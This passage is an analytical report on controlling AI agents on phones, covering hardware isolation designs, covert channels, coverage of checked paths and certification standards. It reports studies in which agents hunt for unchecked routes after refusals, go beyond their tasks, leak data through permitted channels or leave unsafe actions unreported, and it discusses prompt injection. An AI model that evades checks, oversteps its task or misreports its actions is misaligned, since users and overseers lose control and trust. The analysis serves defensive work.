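SeCloak can switch off the microphone by checking only which peripheral a request is for. Deciding whether Tax Return.pdf should go to Alice requires reading the file and the recipient, but the requests that SeCloak intercepts contain neither. They only instruct the Wi-Fi chip to start a transfer. SeCloak is fast because the data itself never passes through the secure kernel, but this also means it cannot check messages.

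Sending all outgoing data through the secure kernel would not help much, since apps have usually encrypted it by then. The kernel would have to take over the part of each messaging app that prepares and encrypts a message. It would then need to handle many file formats and network protocols, and would soon be too large to meet Anderson's third requirement, that it be small enough to test completely.

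Switching the network off would stop the tax return from reaching a stranger, but it would also stop it from reaching Alice. On-off control works better for sensors the user doesn't currently need than for an agent that is supposed to send things.

#### Accountable paths

The second system in Lentz's thesis, AIO, is meant to allow finer control. An *accountable path* is the chain of software between an application and a piece of hardware, and the rules about the data that flows along it. AIO divides this software into isolated modules and controls what passes between them. It treats the whole of Android as one untrusted module.

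In Lentz's main example, a bank supplies a module that asks the user to confirm each payment. The module has its own path to the screen and the touch sensor, so a compromised Android cannot change the amount or fake the confirmation. A user could also set a rule that only the bank's server may receive a PIN typed on the touchscreen, or that an app may receive only an approximate location.

AIO can also give the bank signed evidence of which modules make up the path. Unlike ordinary attestation, this evidence helps show whether a check can be bypassed, at least on the hardware AIO accounts for. The phone maker, the user and the bank can each contribute modules or rules without fully trusting one another.

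Lentz built a prototype of AIO on a development board with TrustZone. With this design, someone still has to write a module that can interpret each action. That is manageable for a bank payment, which has an amount and a payee. For messages, each developer would have to move into a module the part of the app that assembles the final message.

### TEEtime: giving peripherals to isolated domains

*It's TEEtime* (Groschupp, Kuhne and colleagues, 2022) proposes running whole applications beside Android and giving them direct control of peripherals. Each application runs in a *domain* with its own memory and processor time, and Android is just another domain. The secure monitor assigns peripherals to domains and sets the chip's controllers to enforce the assignments.

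Interrupts were the main technical difficulty for TEEtime. If Android received the screen's interrupts while another domain was using the screen, they could reveal that domain's activity or let Android disrupt it. When domains take turns, the monitor holds back the interrupts of any domain that isn't running. When domains run at the same time on separate cores, it sends each peripheral's interrupts to the core of the domain that owns the peripheral.

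One example domain is a messaging app that gets sole control of the screen when the user presses a button. Android still controls the network and storage, but the app encrypts everything before passing it to Android. A compromised Android can delay or drop a message but cannot read it or change the recipient unnoticed.

This arrangement could provide the final check that Das wants. The agent could run in Android and propose a message, while the messaging domain would show the user the actual file and recipient and send the message only after the user approved. This would protect the tax return only if Android never had a readable copy, because a compromised Android could send a file from its ordinary storage to a stranger without using the messaging domain.

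#### What the prototype showed

TEEtime adds 859 lines to about 54,600 lines of existing firmware. Storage and network access through Android were slow:

| Task | Slowdown compared with direct access |
|---|---|
| Reading files, domains on separate cores | 3.5 times |
| Reading files, domains taking turns | 8.6 times |
| Network requests | About 10 times |

Most of the network slowdown came from the program that relayed the traffic. Android itself showed no noticeable slowdown. All these figures come from an emulator that does not reproduce real hardware's timing, so they are only a rough guide.

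More importantly, the emulator's address-space controller could not block access to peripherals. The prototype recorded which domain should own each peripheral, but nothing enforced the assignment. Groschupp and colleagues tried four development boards and found none suitable. Most lacked the manufacturer documentation needed to configure the controller. On the Qualcomm Snapdragon board, the closest of the four to a current phone, they could not install firmware at the necessary level.

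*It's TEEtime* (Shinde, 2023), a set of slides on the project, describes the change as "only firmware modifications". The slides list phones and development boards among the platforms but give no separate results for them. The design appears to need only firmware changes on a chip with suitable controllers, but the published tests do not identify a phone with such a chip. A phone maker could more easily find out whether a phone has one, since it can get the documentation and sign the firmware.

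### Protected virtual machines and the Secure Enclave

Android can already isolate software from its own kernel. A *hypervisor* is a program that runs virtual machines and has more power than the operating systems inside them. Google's hypervisor, pKVM, can run a sensitive service, such as the one that stores keys, in a *protected virtual machine* whose memory Android's kernel cannot read.

A protected virtual machine would work well for applying a check's rules or keeping a running total, but it would be a poor place for an approval screen because Android still operates the peripherals for it. Groschupp and colleagues point out that Android can observe and manipulate everything that passes between the virtual machine and a peripheral. Encryption can protect network traffic, but it can't protect what appears on the screen, because the user has to be able to read it.

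Adding protected virtual machines to a phone falls between an operating-system update and a firmware change. Android's hypervisor, pKVM, comes with the kernel but runs at a more privileged level of the processor. Some chip makers already run their own hypervisor at that level, such as Qualcomm's Gunyah. If both ran there, they would not be isolated from each other, so adding pKVM to such a phone may need the chip maker's help.

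Apple's Secure Enclave keeps keys safe even if an attacker controls iOS, but only Apple can change the software it runs. Apple could probably use it to validate a proposal and issue a single-use permission, which is the first half of Das's scheme. The Secure Enclave could not make the final check, because iOS and its apps assemble and send messages outside it.

### AgenTEE: hardware that phones do not yet have

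The Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) extends Arm's newer processors with isolated virtual machines called *realms*. The hardware blocks the operating system and the hypervisor from a realm's memory. Realms can run ordinary software and don't have TrustZone's tight memory limits, so they have room for a language model.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent program, the model and outside companies' apps into separate realms. Each company checks signed evidence about its realm before sending it any secrets. The realms then exchange data through shared memory that Android cannot read. The program that manages the realms, with about 27,000 lines of code, has to be trustworthy, but the hypervisor, with about 300,000 lines, no longer does.

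Abdollahi and colleagues tested a chatbot and a trip planner, each with two small models. AgenTEE added less than 5.15% to the response time compared with running the agent and the model as ordinary programs. With the larger model, the median time for a single chatbot answer was about 290 seconds with AgenTEE and 278 without it. Both times were long because the test board was slow and the model ran without an accelerator. The experiment measured only communication between the agent and the model, and included no attacks or actions with outside effects.

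AgenTEE's threat model is almost the reverse of the one in the Siri dispute. AgenTEE protects companies' models, prompts and code from the phone and from one another. It assumes that users trust their own operating system, and their requests reach the agent through an ordinary app. A compromised Android could therefore forge a request to send the tax return to a stranger, and the protected agent would carry it out. Realms do not prevent prompt injection either, because an email can still mislead an agent running inside one.

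Realms could still close some paths. If a realm held the only copy of the login for a mail account, malware in Android would have to go through the realm to use the account, and the realm could require the user's approval. But Android would still control the screen, so the user would need another device or a trusted display to approve safely.

AgenTEE needs a processor with CCA, which no phone on sale appeared to have when Abdollahi and colleagues published in April 2026. They wrote that no hardware with native CCA support was commercially available, and they used a board that imitates it. CCA is an optional extension, so even an Armv9 chip may lack it. AgenTEE therefore requires new chips, while SeCloak and TEEtime do not.

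### What an IOMMU can and cannot stop

All of these designs can fail if a peripheral can overwrite the memory of the software that protects the phone. An IOMMU checks each peripheral's requests to main memory against a table of the areas that peripheral may use, and blocks requests for any other address.

The protection depends on which software controls the table. If the operating system's kernel controls it, an attacker who takes over the kernel can give the modem access to all the memory the kernel can reach. A hypervisor or a program on the secure side can prevent this by controlling the table instead. On SeCloak's test chip, the secure kernel similarly kept peripherals out of secure memory by classing them as ordinary.

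Even a correctly configured IOMMU controls only access to memory:

| What a hostile modem tries to do | Can an IOMMU stop it? |
|---|---|
| Read the tax return in an app's memory | Yes, if that area is not in the modem's table |
| Overwrite the code of a check | Yes, if that area is not in the modem's table |
| Copy unencrypted data that Android gives it to send | No |
| Send a text message of its own | No |
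| Delay or drop a message to Alice | No |

Cameras and microphones have the same gap. An IOMMU can limit where in main memory a recording goes, but it cannot detect or stop the recording itself. If the component can store or transmit data by itself, the recording does not have to pass through main memory. A claim about what a component records or transmits therefore depends on its firmware, unless other hardware can cut it off.

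### What new hardware could add

A physical switch that cuts power to the modem would stop it from transmitting even if its firmware were hostile. The switch would close the gap in SeCloak's on-off control, and no agent could flip it. The phone maker would have to wire it directly to the power supply, because firmware could ignore a switch that only sent a signal. Like SeCloak, though, the switch couldn't control which messages go out while the modem is on.

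Approval also needs physical parts. SeCloak relies on a light and buttons that the secure side can control exclusively, and TEEtime uses a similar light to show which domain controls the screen. A phone without a spare light would need another indicator that Android cannot imitate. If no existing component could serve as that indicator, even a firmware-based design would need new wiring for it.

Other improvements would require changes to the chip itself. Groschupp and colleagues suggest an interrupt controller that lets only the core receiving an interrupt change that interrupt's settings. TEEtime works without this controller, but the secure monitor then has to check every change. A planned extension to CCA would let realms use accelerators directly, which should make models in realms run faster.

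A more radical approach is to give sensitive programs their own hardware. In a later version of their paper, Groschupp and colleagues discuss a 2023 design by Yao and colleagues that divides a phone into physically separate parts. A program then shares less hardware with Android, so it depends on far fewer components. But the maker has to fix each part's share of the memory and processor cores at the factory, so Android can't use them when they are idle. The design also has no general way to handle interrupts. Groschupp and colleagues consider its hardware changes impractical for current and even future phones, but they are promoting a competing design.

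Lentz argues against putting too much of the check into hardware. Hardware is in the best position to stop a request, but little information is available to it about what the request means, and it is hard to change when a new attack appears. Lentz prefers simple hardware controls with a small, isolated software layer above them that applies the rules. Many existing chips have some of these controls, so documentation and access to firmware may do more for phones already in use than a new chip would.

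## Which effects need every path closed?

Das's draft requires a check on every path to every effect. Existing phones cannot provide this, but for many effects they don't have to. An unchecked path does no harm if the attacker cannot reach it, or if the request that comes out of it achieves nothing.

### A test for each path

The test takes one effect and one assumed attacker. The phone maker lists the paths that could produce the effect, and every path on the list must meet at least one of these conditions:

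- the action has to pass a check on that path;
- the path is out of the attacker's reach;
- the path is useless to the attacker, because the receiver acts only on proof that the user approved.

A phone can handle different paths to the same effect in different ways. To control bank transfers, it might check an agent's taps in the banking app, leave the modem's firmware unchecked because a malicious email cannot reprogram it, and rely on the bank to refuse transfers made with a stolen password.

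A check is enough if it judges correctly and nothing can get around it. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) looks for ways around a check by mapping the tools, programs and data stores an agent can reach. It counts a type of action as protected only if every path with an equivalent effect goes through the check. Its tests found 11 bypasses, all on paths it does not claim are protected. This is weaker evidence of protection than it sounds, because finding a bypass was itself a reason to exclude a path from the claim.

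Coverage also has to be worked out separately for each effect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes an enclosure that forces all of a tool's network traffic through a gate. The gate covers emails and payments, but it doesn't cover deleting local files or passing data to another program on the same computer, because those actions don't use the network.

A path the agent can't reach needs no check, and making a path unreachable doesn't require sealing the agent off completely. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a system in which an agent must prove mathematically that each action respects an agreed contract. They run the agent in a sealed environment but note that this is more than safety requires. An agent can keep direct access to a service if nothing it could do there would break the contract. For instance, an agent with read-only access to a calendar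 can't use it to make a payment. This condition no longer holds if an attacker gains a way to break the contract through the service, perhaps from a kernel flaw, a saved password or an update that gives the agent another tool.

When the receiving service requires proof of permission, a request without that proof has no effect. This protection fails if the service can be reached another way with weaker checks, if it accepts a permission that has already been used, or if an attacker breaks into it. *Matoi* (2026) tests a refund service that rejects altered and excessive requests, but does not claim that the service can withstand someone with access to its database or signing key.

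### Five effects compared

| Effect | Can the receiver demand proof? | Paths that need a check or must be out of reach | What would break the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer that the bank accepts only with a signed approval | Yes | Those that could forge an approval or mislead the user about it | Another way into the account, such as telephone banking without a signature |
| Text message | Not normally, since the network accepts messages from any phone with a working SIM | All of them, including the modem and the SIM | Modem firmware that sends a text by itself |
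| Microphone recording | No, because the phone can record without anyone else taking part | All paths from the microphone to a component that can store or send sound | A compromised driver or audio chip |
| File deletion | Only for a copy held by an outside service | All paths that can erase the file, unless a safe copy exists | An agent that can erase the backup too |
| Leak of a secret | No, because the receiver is the attacker | All paths out of every component that can read the secret | One open path, even a slow one |

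"All" in the table means every path the assumed attacker can reach, which excludes the modem's firmware if the attacker can only plant text.

### Integrity and secrecy

The bank transfer and the leaked secret are at opposite ends of the table because they need different kinds of protection. The transfer needs *integrity*, which means that nobody can make an unauthorized change, and the secret needs *secrecy*, which means that nobody can learn something they shouldn't.

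Suppose a bank receives requests to send €5,000 to a stranger from a hostile app, a compromised modem and a thief with the user's password. The bank requires an unused signature, made in the phone's secure hardware, that covers this amount and payee. None of the requests has one, so the bank refuses them all, however many paths lead out of the phone. The user still depends on the signing key and the screen that showed the payment, but those are far fewer components than the whole phone.

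A signature check by the recipient can't keep a secret from leaking. If the agent sends the user's PIN to an attacker's server, that server will accept it without a signature. Checking nine of ten paths out of the phone protects the PIN only if the attacker cannot use the tenth. *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) makes the same distinction for cryptographic keys. A check at the verifier needs only an honest verifier, but it doesn't confine the key, so anyone who gets around the check can use the key for other purposes.

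The easiest way to reduce the number of paths is to keep the secret away from the agent. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, an agent arranging a trip needs to send a passport to a consulate. The surrounding system holds the passport and, at the agent's request, sends it only to approved recipients. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the system refuses. The agent can't leak the passport any other way, because it never receives its contents.

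A phone could treat Tax Return.pdf the same way, giving the agent a reference to the file and leaving the messaging app to attach it. But this wouldn't work if the user asked the agent to summarise the return, since the agent would have to read it.

### Covert channels

Secrets can also escape through channels that nobody designed to carry information. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. He divided the possible leaks into three kinds.

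*Storage channels* use anything the program can change and an outsider can read, such as an ordinary file or a file lock. If the system refuses to open a file that is already in use, a program can signal 1 by holding the file open and 0 by closing it. With two more files to signal "sent" and "received", it can transmit a stream of bits.

*Legitimate channels* are outputs the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example was the bill, whose amount could encode private data. A fixed format for bills might reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero.

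A *covert channel* carries information through something that was never meant to carry it. For example, one program can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another can detect the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Other activity adds noise, but a suitable encoding can still get the message through slowly.

An agent's most practical way to leak data is probably through channels it is allowed to use. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a rule that approved a destination without checking what the agent sent there. A phone agent allowed to look things up on a website could put the user's PIN in the search terms, where the site's owner can read it.

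Lampson's basic remedy was to list every channel and block each one, but he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. The customer could instead decide what goes into legitimate and covert channels, for example by calculating the bill from published prices. To control a covert channel this way, the system might have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity. A less demanding option was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would make them unreasonably slow.

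A rate limit protects long secrets better than short ones. At one bit per second, a 5-megabyte scan of a tax return would take about 15 months to leak. A six-digit PIN, which needs about 20 bits, would take about 20 seconds. An agent that had read the return could also send just the user's income, which is about as short as the PIN. So a phone maker can rarely promise perfect secrecy for a short secret once an agent that leaks deliberately has read it. New chips alone wouldn't change this, because programs that share a processor or a network connection can affect each other in measurable ways.

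### Mistakes and deliberate search

Closing only some of the paths to an effect can still stop many wrongful actions. How many it stops depends on whether the agent comes across an open path by accident or looks for one.

Suppose an agent makes N wrongful attempts on a phone where a share c of the paths has a check. With probability q, the agent knows an open path and uses it. Otherwise it chooses a path without regard to the checks, and the chance that this path is open is 1 − c. The expected number of attempts that escape is

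N[(1 − q)(1 − c) + q]

For 100 attempts, this gives:

| Chance that the agent knows an open path (q) | Escapes with 90% of paths checked | Escapes with 99% checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

Raising coverage from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the escapes by an agent that only makes mistakes, but none of the escapes by an agent that always knows an open path. That second agent's attempts stop escaping only when every path is closed, because there is then no open path to know and q is zero.

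These numbers are illustrative. The formula assumes that every check blocks every wrongful action, that an agent without knowledge is equally likely to choose any path, that q is the same for each attempt, and that the agent gives up after one refusal.

Real agents don't use all paths equally, so for mistakes, c should be the share of attempts that meet a check, which may be much higher or lower than the share of paths that have one. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths for agents on Linux computers. By their analysis, a simple gateway for tool calls checks one of the paths, an agent program's own permission system checks five, and a check in the kernel could cover 13. The gateway might still catch most mistakes if the agent nearly always uses that one path. Adding the gateway to the agent's permission system would not close more paths, because five of the 15 avoid every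 check above the kernel.

Actual coverage can also be lower than a design suggests. When Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 test actions against a real kernel-level control, it checked seven and missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls. They tested only four of the 15 paths and did not measure whether the checks made correct decisions.

Agents may also keep trying after a refusal. *Permission Denied* (2026) counted the operations that a restrictive policy refused to coding agents. Runs that hit the network block averaged 10.5 refusals, while runs refused for missing privileges averaged 1.4. If an agent tried ten paths at random and each had a 10% chance of being open, it would find an open one about 65% of the time. That figure is not a forecast, because many of the real retries may have hit the same block again, but persistence can help even an agent that knows nothing about the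 checks.

### Is partial coverage worth having?

One position is that most failures are mistakes, so a phone maker should check the common paths now rather than wait until it can check them all. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) takes this approach. It identifies the most frequent failures in agents' tool calls and adds simple rules to catch three of them. The rules either block the call or return feedback on what the agent should correct.

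*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) gives some evidence that attempts to cross a boundary can be rare. Three coding agents worked on tasks that tempted them to use a forbidden route, such as an administrator's command or an access token left in a file. In 90 steps behind a gate, the agents made five attempts, and the gate blocked all of them. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service itself refused three. But the gate covered the only route to that service, so the experiment supports a well-placed check more than it supports partial coverage. All five attempts came from one agent, which in one case listed the computer's running processes after its first refusals and could see the gate among them.

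The opposing position is that partial coverage misleads people, because capable agents look for paths that aren't covered. They may do so even when there is no attacker and they are only trying to finish the task. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated errors such as missing files and unavailable web pages. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs, the agents did something unsafe of at least medium severity. During an early trial, an agent that couldn't find a file on a researcher's website wrote a program to guess other addresses, then searched the researcher's public code repositories and read every text file there. One file contained test questions about biological weapons, and OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using.

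The 65% figure doesn't measure how often agents get around a check, because Jha and colleagues caused the errors on purpose, gave several of the agents full command-line access and counted misleading reports as unsafe behaviour. Still, their results make it hard to separate mistakes from searches, since the agent starts with a harmless obstacle and ends up looking for open paths. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, call this kind of behaviour overeagerness and distinguish it from scheming against the user. Most of the cases they found were mild, but the rate varied greatly with the situation, so no single value of q describes an agent.

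Partial coverage is worth having, but its value depends mostly on which paths remain open. If an assistant is barred from the messaging app's programming interface but can still tap "send" on the screen, q is close to 1. If the only open path runs through the modem's firmware, q is close to 0 for an assistant that has merely read a malicious email. A phone maker with limited time should first close the paths an agent would try after a refusal.

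The maker should also describe the result accurately. *ZeroGate* says that operators must leave uncovered routes out of any claim about enforcement. It may be fair to say that a phone with 90% coverage "blocks most accidental messages", but it is not fair to say that it "prevents unauthorized messages". Das's warning that one open path defeats the design is correct for an attacker who can find and use that path, but too strong for accidents.

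### Size and reversibility of harm

The calculation counts every escape equally, but ten notes filed in the wrong folder are a nuisance, while ten large payments could empty an account. One response is to limit the harm instead of closing more paths. If the bank limits the agent's spending to €50 a day, the user can lose at most €50 a day, however many open paths the phone has.

Another is to make the effect reversible. If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days and the agent can't shorten that period, it's tolerable for the checks to miss a few deletions. But the user has to notice them in time, and in half of the unsafe cases that Jha and colleagues observed, the agent did not report what it had done. Leaks are even harder to notice because, as Lampson pointed out, a program that leaks data usually leaves no sign, unlike one that does its job badly and produces wrong results.

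A user who learns that a password was stolen can change it, but nobody can make a stranger forget a tax return or a recorded conversation. Ciliberto and colleagues argue for preventing breaches partly because compensation cannot undo every harm. For data whose leak cannot be undone, a low average number of escapes is not enough, so the phone maker has to close every path within the attacker's reach or keep the data where the agent cannot read it.

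## Which assurance levels demand control of every path?

A phone maker that has closed every path within an attacker's reach still has to convince banks, employers or regulators that it has done so. Published assurance levels specify the evidence required. They cover both *strength of protection*, meaning which attacks a product stops, and *strength of evidence*, meaning how much reason there is to believe it stops them. The two are separate, though easy to confuse, since a laboratory might thoroughly confirm that a weak check works as described.

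In the main standards, even grades well below the top require a check that nobody can bypass. The top grades mostly add requirements to withstand stronger attackers or provide better evidence. The schemes now used for phones require such a check only for functions the maker has declared, so a certified phone can still have uncontrolled paths to an effect.

### The American criteria of 1985

The US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria graded whole computer systems, from D for minimal protection to A1 for a verified design. Each class specified both the protection a system had to provide and the evidence required for it. Four of the classes show where control of every path becomes a requirement.

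| Requirement | C2 | B2 | B3 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources the checks cover | May be "a defined subset" | Everything that outside programs can reach, directly or indirectly | As B2 | As B2 |
| Explanation of why nobody can bypass the checks | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Covert channels | No search | Search for storage channels | Search for all kinds | Search using formal methods |
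| Result of security testing | No obvious way around the checks | "Relatively resistant to penetration" | No design flaws found | As B3 |
| Link between policy and design | General description | Mathematical model of the policy | Convincing argument that the design fits the model | Formal design specification, checked against the model |

B3 is the first class that demands complete mediation outright, though requirements concerning the reference monitor begin earlier. The introduction to division B, which begins with class B1, calls for evidence that the maker has implemented the reference monitor concept. At B2 the maker has to explain in writing why the mechanism resists tampering and "cannot be bypassed". At B3 the trusted computing base must meet all three of Anderson's requirements, including that it "mediate all accesses of subjects to objects".

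A1 adds no protection beyond B3. The criteria call A1 systems "functionally equivalent" to B3 systems and say that A1 adds no architectural features, but the maker of an A1 system has to prove more about it.

Under Das's exception, showing that every path is controlled may require new hardware. The 1985 criteria first require control of every path at B3, one class below the top class, A1. Moving from B3 to A1 would change the proof but might not require further hardware changes.

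The criteria do not call for special hardware either. From B2 upwards, the trusted computing base must make "effective use of available hardware" to separate the parts that matter for protection from the rest. Closed firmware is a bigger obstacle. At B3 the maker must show, at least informally, that the hardware, firmware and software of the trusted computing base match the design. A phone maker could do this for a modem only if the modem's supplier opened its firmware to inspection. Otherwise the maker would have to isolate the modem so well that the security claim no longer depended on it. If the phone's existing chip can't do that, the maker would need a new one.

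B3 would also affect how a phone asks the user for approval. Both B2 and B3 require a *trusted path*, a protected connection between the user and the trusted computing base. B2 requires it for logging in, while B3 requires it whenever the system must be sure it is dealing with the user, which presumably includes approving an agent's payment. At B3 the path must also be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". An ordinary phone prompt would not qualify if an attacker controlled the operating system.

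Even A1, the top grade, did not require makers to close every leak. They had to look for covert channels and estimate how much information each could carry, and at A1 they also had to justify leaving any known channel in place. A system could therefore earn A1 and still leak slowly, which fits Lampson's doubts about finding and blocking every channel.

### How the Common Criteria treat bypass

The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the American classes, specify a product's protections separately from the amount of evidence required for them. The maker writes a *security target*, which lists the product's security functions, the threats they address and the assumptions they rest on. The part of the product this document covers is the *target of evaluation*. The amount of evidence is traditionally set by one of seven packages called evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1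 to EAL7.

From EAL2 upwards, every package includes a requirement for the security architecture, ADV_ARC. The developer must design the product so that its security features "cannot be bypassed" and can protect themselves from tampering, and must explain how. The requirement is the same at EAL2 and EAL7. What rises is the amount of design evidence and the strength of the attacker whom the evaluators imitate. A second requirement, AVA_VAN, sets the attacker's strength:

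| Vulnerability analysis | Attacker the product must resist | Packages that include it |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic, with a search of public sources for known flaws | EAL1 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic, with the evaluators' own analysis of the design | EAL2 and EAL3 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic | EAL4 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | EAL5 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | EAL6 and EAL7 |

Evaluators rate an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. An email with hidden instructions would probably rate low, and the attack on Kaspersky's iPhones would probably rate near the top. A maker can also raise one requirement without raising the others. Makers of smart-card chips, for example, often combine a middle package with AVA_VAN.5.

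Anderson's requirements enter these packages at different levels. The rule against bypass applies from EAL2, but the nearest equivalent to his demand for a small mechanism, a requirement that the security functions have minimally complex internals, applies only from EAL6. This helps explain Das's two statements. An open path around a declared function is a failure at nearly every level, so the warning about a single open path isn't specific to the highest one. Proving that no such path exists gets much harder as the level rises, and a simpler chip may make that proof easier.

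#### Why a high grade covers only the declared target

Suppose a developer declares that its messaging app sends no file without the user's approval, and earns EAL7 for that function. The app's check stops an agent from sending Tax Return.pdf, so the agent emails the file to a stranger. The certificate is still accurate, because the email did not use the declared function. To certify the effect the user cares about, someone would have to declare that no file leaves the phone without the user's approval. The target of evaluation would then have to include every app, driver and radio that can send a file.

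Assumptions can also limit what a certificate covers. The security requirements for Motorola's phones on Android 15 include a condition that information can't pass between certain internal and external networks without going through the phone. A second connection between those networks would bypass the phone. But the condition concerns the phone's surroundings, so whoever runs the networks has to prevent such a connection, and the phone's evaluators assume the condition holds.

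### What phone certification requires of the modem

Phones sold to the US government usually go through Common Criteria evaluation under the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the American scheme. NIAP publishes *protection profiles*, standard sets of requirements for a type of product. Its profile for phones and tablets is *Mobile Device Fundamentals* (2022).

One of the profile's requirements nearly addresses the question about modems. The phone must prevent code on any baseband processor from reaching the main processor's resources "except when mediated by" the main processor. These resources include memory and storage, the touchscreen, the USB controller, the camera, the microphone and the location sensor. "Baseband processor" covers every radio processor in the phone, so the requirement also applies to Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips.

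The modem requirement is not mandatory in the main body of the profile. It is one of the "objective" requirements, which cover functions not yet widely available in commercial products. The profile encourages makers to adopt these and says that future versions will include them in the baseline. Some have already been added. In 2015, for example, NIAP made it mandatory to disable JTAG, a debugging connection that can expose a chip's inner workings. The modem requirement was still optional in the 2022 version, although particular uses of the profile can make such requirements compulsory.

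Motorola claims the modem requirement for its phones on Android 15, which shows that a maker can meet it, as the profile defines it, on existing hardware. But the evidence behind the claim is thin. The evaluator reads the maker's high-level account of how the processors communicate and which resources they share, then confirms that the described design isolates the modem from the main processor's memory, peripherals and sensors. The profile specifies no test for this requirement, so nobody has to run hostile code on the modem and see what it can reach.

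The requirement also does not stop a modem from sending a premium-rate text on its own, because that uses none of the protected resources. Most of the profile's other requirements apply only to software on the main processor. For example, an optional requirement to check the integrity of code that runs after the kernel loads excludes software on other processors. NIAP says it plans to extend the requirements on integrity, access control and resistance to attack to the modem.

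The general standard of evidence is not high either. The profile uses AVA_VAN.1, the lowest level of vulnerability analysis, and does not include ADV_ARC, the security architecture requirement. NIAP relies instead on detailed test instructions for individual requirements, which make results easier to compare between laboratories. For a claim about every path, the missing architectural argument matters more, because a phone can pass every listed test and still have a route that no test covers.

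#### What the Pixel certificates cover

Google's security target for Pixel devices on Android 16 (2026) lists 21 models, from the Pixel 6 to the Pixel 10 series, all with the December 2025 security patches. The physical boundary of the evaluated product is the device's outer case. The evaluation excludes the apps a user runs on Android, which would include an outside company's AI assistant, but it covers the controls that limit what those apps can do. It can therefore support a claim that Android confines the assistant, but offers no assurance about how the assistant behaves within those limits.

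The evaluated configuration is stricter than the way many people use their phones. Among other conditions:

- the phone needs a password lock, without the feature that keeps it unlocked in trusted situations;
- USB debugging must stay off;
- nobody may install apps from unknown sources;
- the apps loaded on it must use a particular security library.

The ban on USB debugging blocks one route to Android's developer command line. A user who turns debugging on for an agent is no longer using the configuration that the laboratory evaluated.

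NIAP's *Google Pixel Devices on Android 16 Validation Report* (2026) is dated 12 May, about five months after the patch level in the security target. According to NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* for Pixels on Android 15, the result applies only to the version and release in its evaluated configuration. Patches released after the one in the security target may well have made the phones safer, but the laboratory did not evaluate them. This matters for agents because a software update can give an assistant a new way to act without changing the phone's hardware.

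A phone may also have a strong component without using it. Most of the listed Pixels let apps store keys in a separate security chip, the Titan M2, but Google notes that no system keys currently use this storage.

### The grade for Android's protected hypervisor

Google announced in August 2025 that its hypervisor, pKVM, had reached SESIP level 5, the highest level of a certification method for connected devices and their components that is based on the Common Criteria. The evaluation included AVA_VAN.5, which required the laboratory to consider attackers of the strongest grade. That vulnerability analysis is far more demanding than the one in NIAP's phone profile.

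The grade covers only the hypervisor, but an agent's action also passes through many other components. Even with a check inside a protected virtual machine, a compromised Android could show the user a false request or send a readable copy of the tax return by another route, and neither would count as a failure of the certified function.

SESIP level 5 therefore provides very strong evidence for a narrow claim, while the phone profile covers a much wider set of claims with less thorough evidence. A phone with both certificates does not have level 5 assurance as a whole. To claim that, the maker would need an argument that the parts fit together without leaving a gap, and neither certificate includes one for an agent's actions.

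The certification does count in favour of Das's view that existing platforms can be useful. It covers software that already runs on phones whose chips and firmware support it, so at least on those phones, the highest grade for a component did not require new chips.

### EU payment rules accept the ordinary phone

European regulators had to decide whether a phone that runs any app its owner installs could be safe enough to approve payments. The EU's technical rules for strong customer authentication, Delegated Regulation 2018/389, call such a phone a *multi-purpose device*. Article 9 permits its use but requires payment providers to reduce the risk that would result from the device being compromised. Their measures must include three things:

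1. "separated secure execution environments" created through the software on the device;
2. ways to ensure that neither the payer nor anyone else has altered the software or the device;
3. ways to limit the consequences if someone has.

The first measure could use a trusted execution environment, but the text does not require a separate chip. The third measure allows for the possibility that the other two may fail. The article does not require a provider to control the phone's modem or every other path out of the phone.

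The regulators could accept this because of what Article 5 requires for a remote electronic payment. The provider must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. This is close to Das's exact-act permission, except that the bank makes the final check, outside the phone.

The display is still a weak point. Article 5 also requires the provider to protect the amount and payee while the payer views them, which is difficult if an attacker controls the operating system. However, wider payment law normally requires the provider to refund a payment that the customer did not authorise. Because the bank can refuse most bad requests and repay many of the losses, the regulators in effect accepted that the phone might fail.

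### Identity wallets go outside the phone for their keys

The EU set stricter requirements for digital identity. Under Regulation 2024/1183, member states must provide wallets that let people prove their identity and other facts about themselves from a phone, and the wallets must meet assurance level "high". Implementing Regulation 2015/1502 requires a means of identification at that level to protect against duplication and tampering by attackers with "high attack potential", and to let its owner reliably protect it against use by others.

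A phone's built-in key storage may not meet this standard. Phones differ widely in hardware, and many have no certificate showing that their storage resists the strongest attackers. The 2024 implementing rules call for AVA_VAN.5 certification of the device that guards the wallet's most important keys. A wallet provider can't assume that every user's phone has such a device, even if some phones contain a chip that would pass.

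The EU's wallet architecture avoids this problem by allowing the certified hardware to be outside the phone. The keys may be in a secure element inside the phone, on a separate smart card, or in a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant machine on the provider's premises that stores keys and signs with them. With a remote module, the phone must prove to the module that its user wants to use the key. Germany's published design uses this remote approach. It allows a government to offer the "high" level to people with existing phones, because the new or certified hardware is in a data centre.

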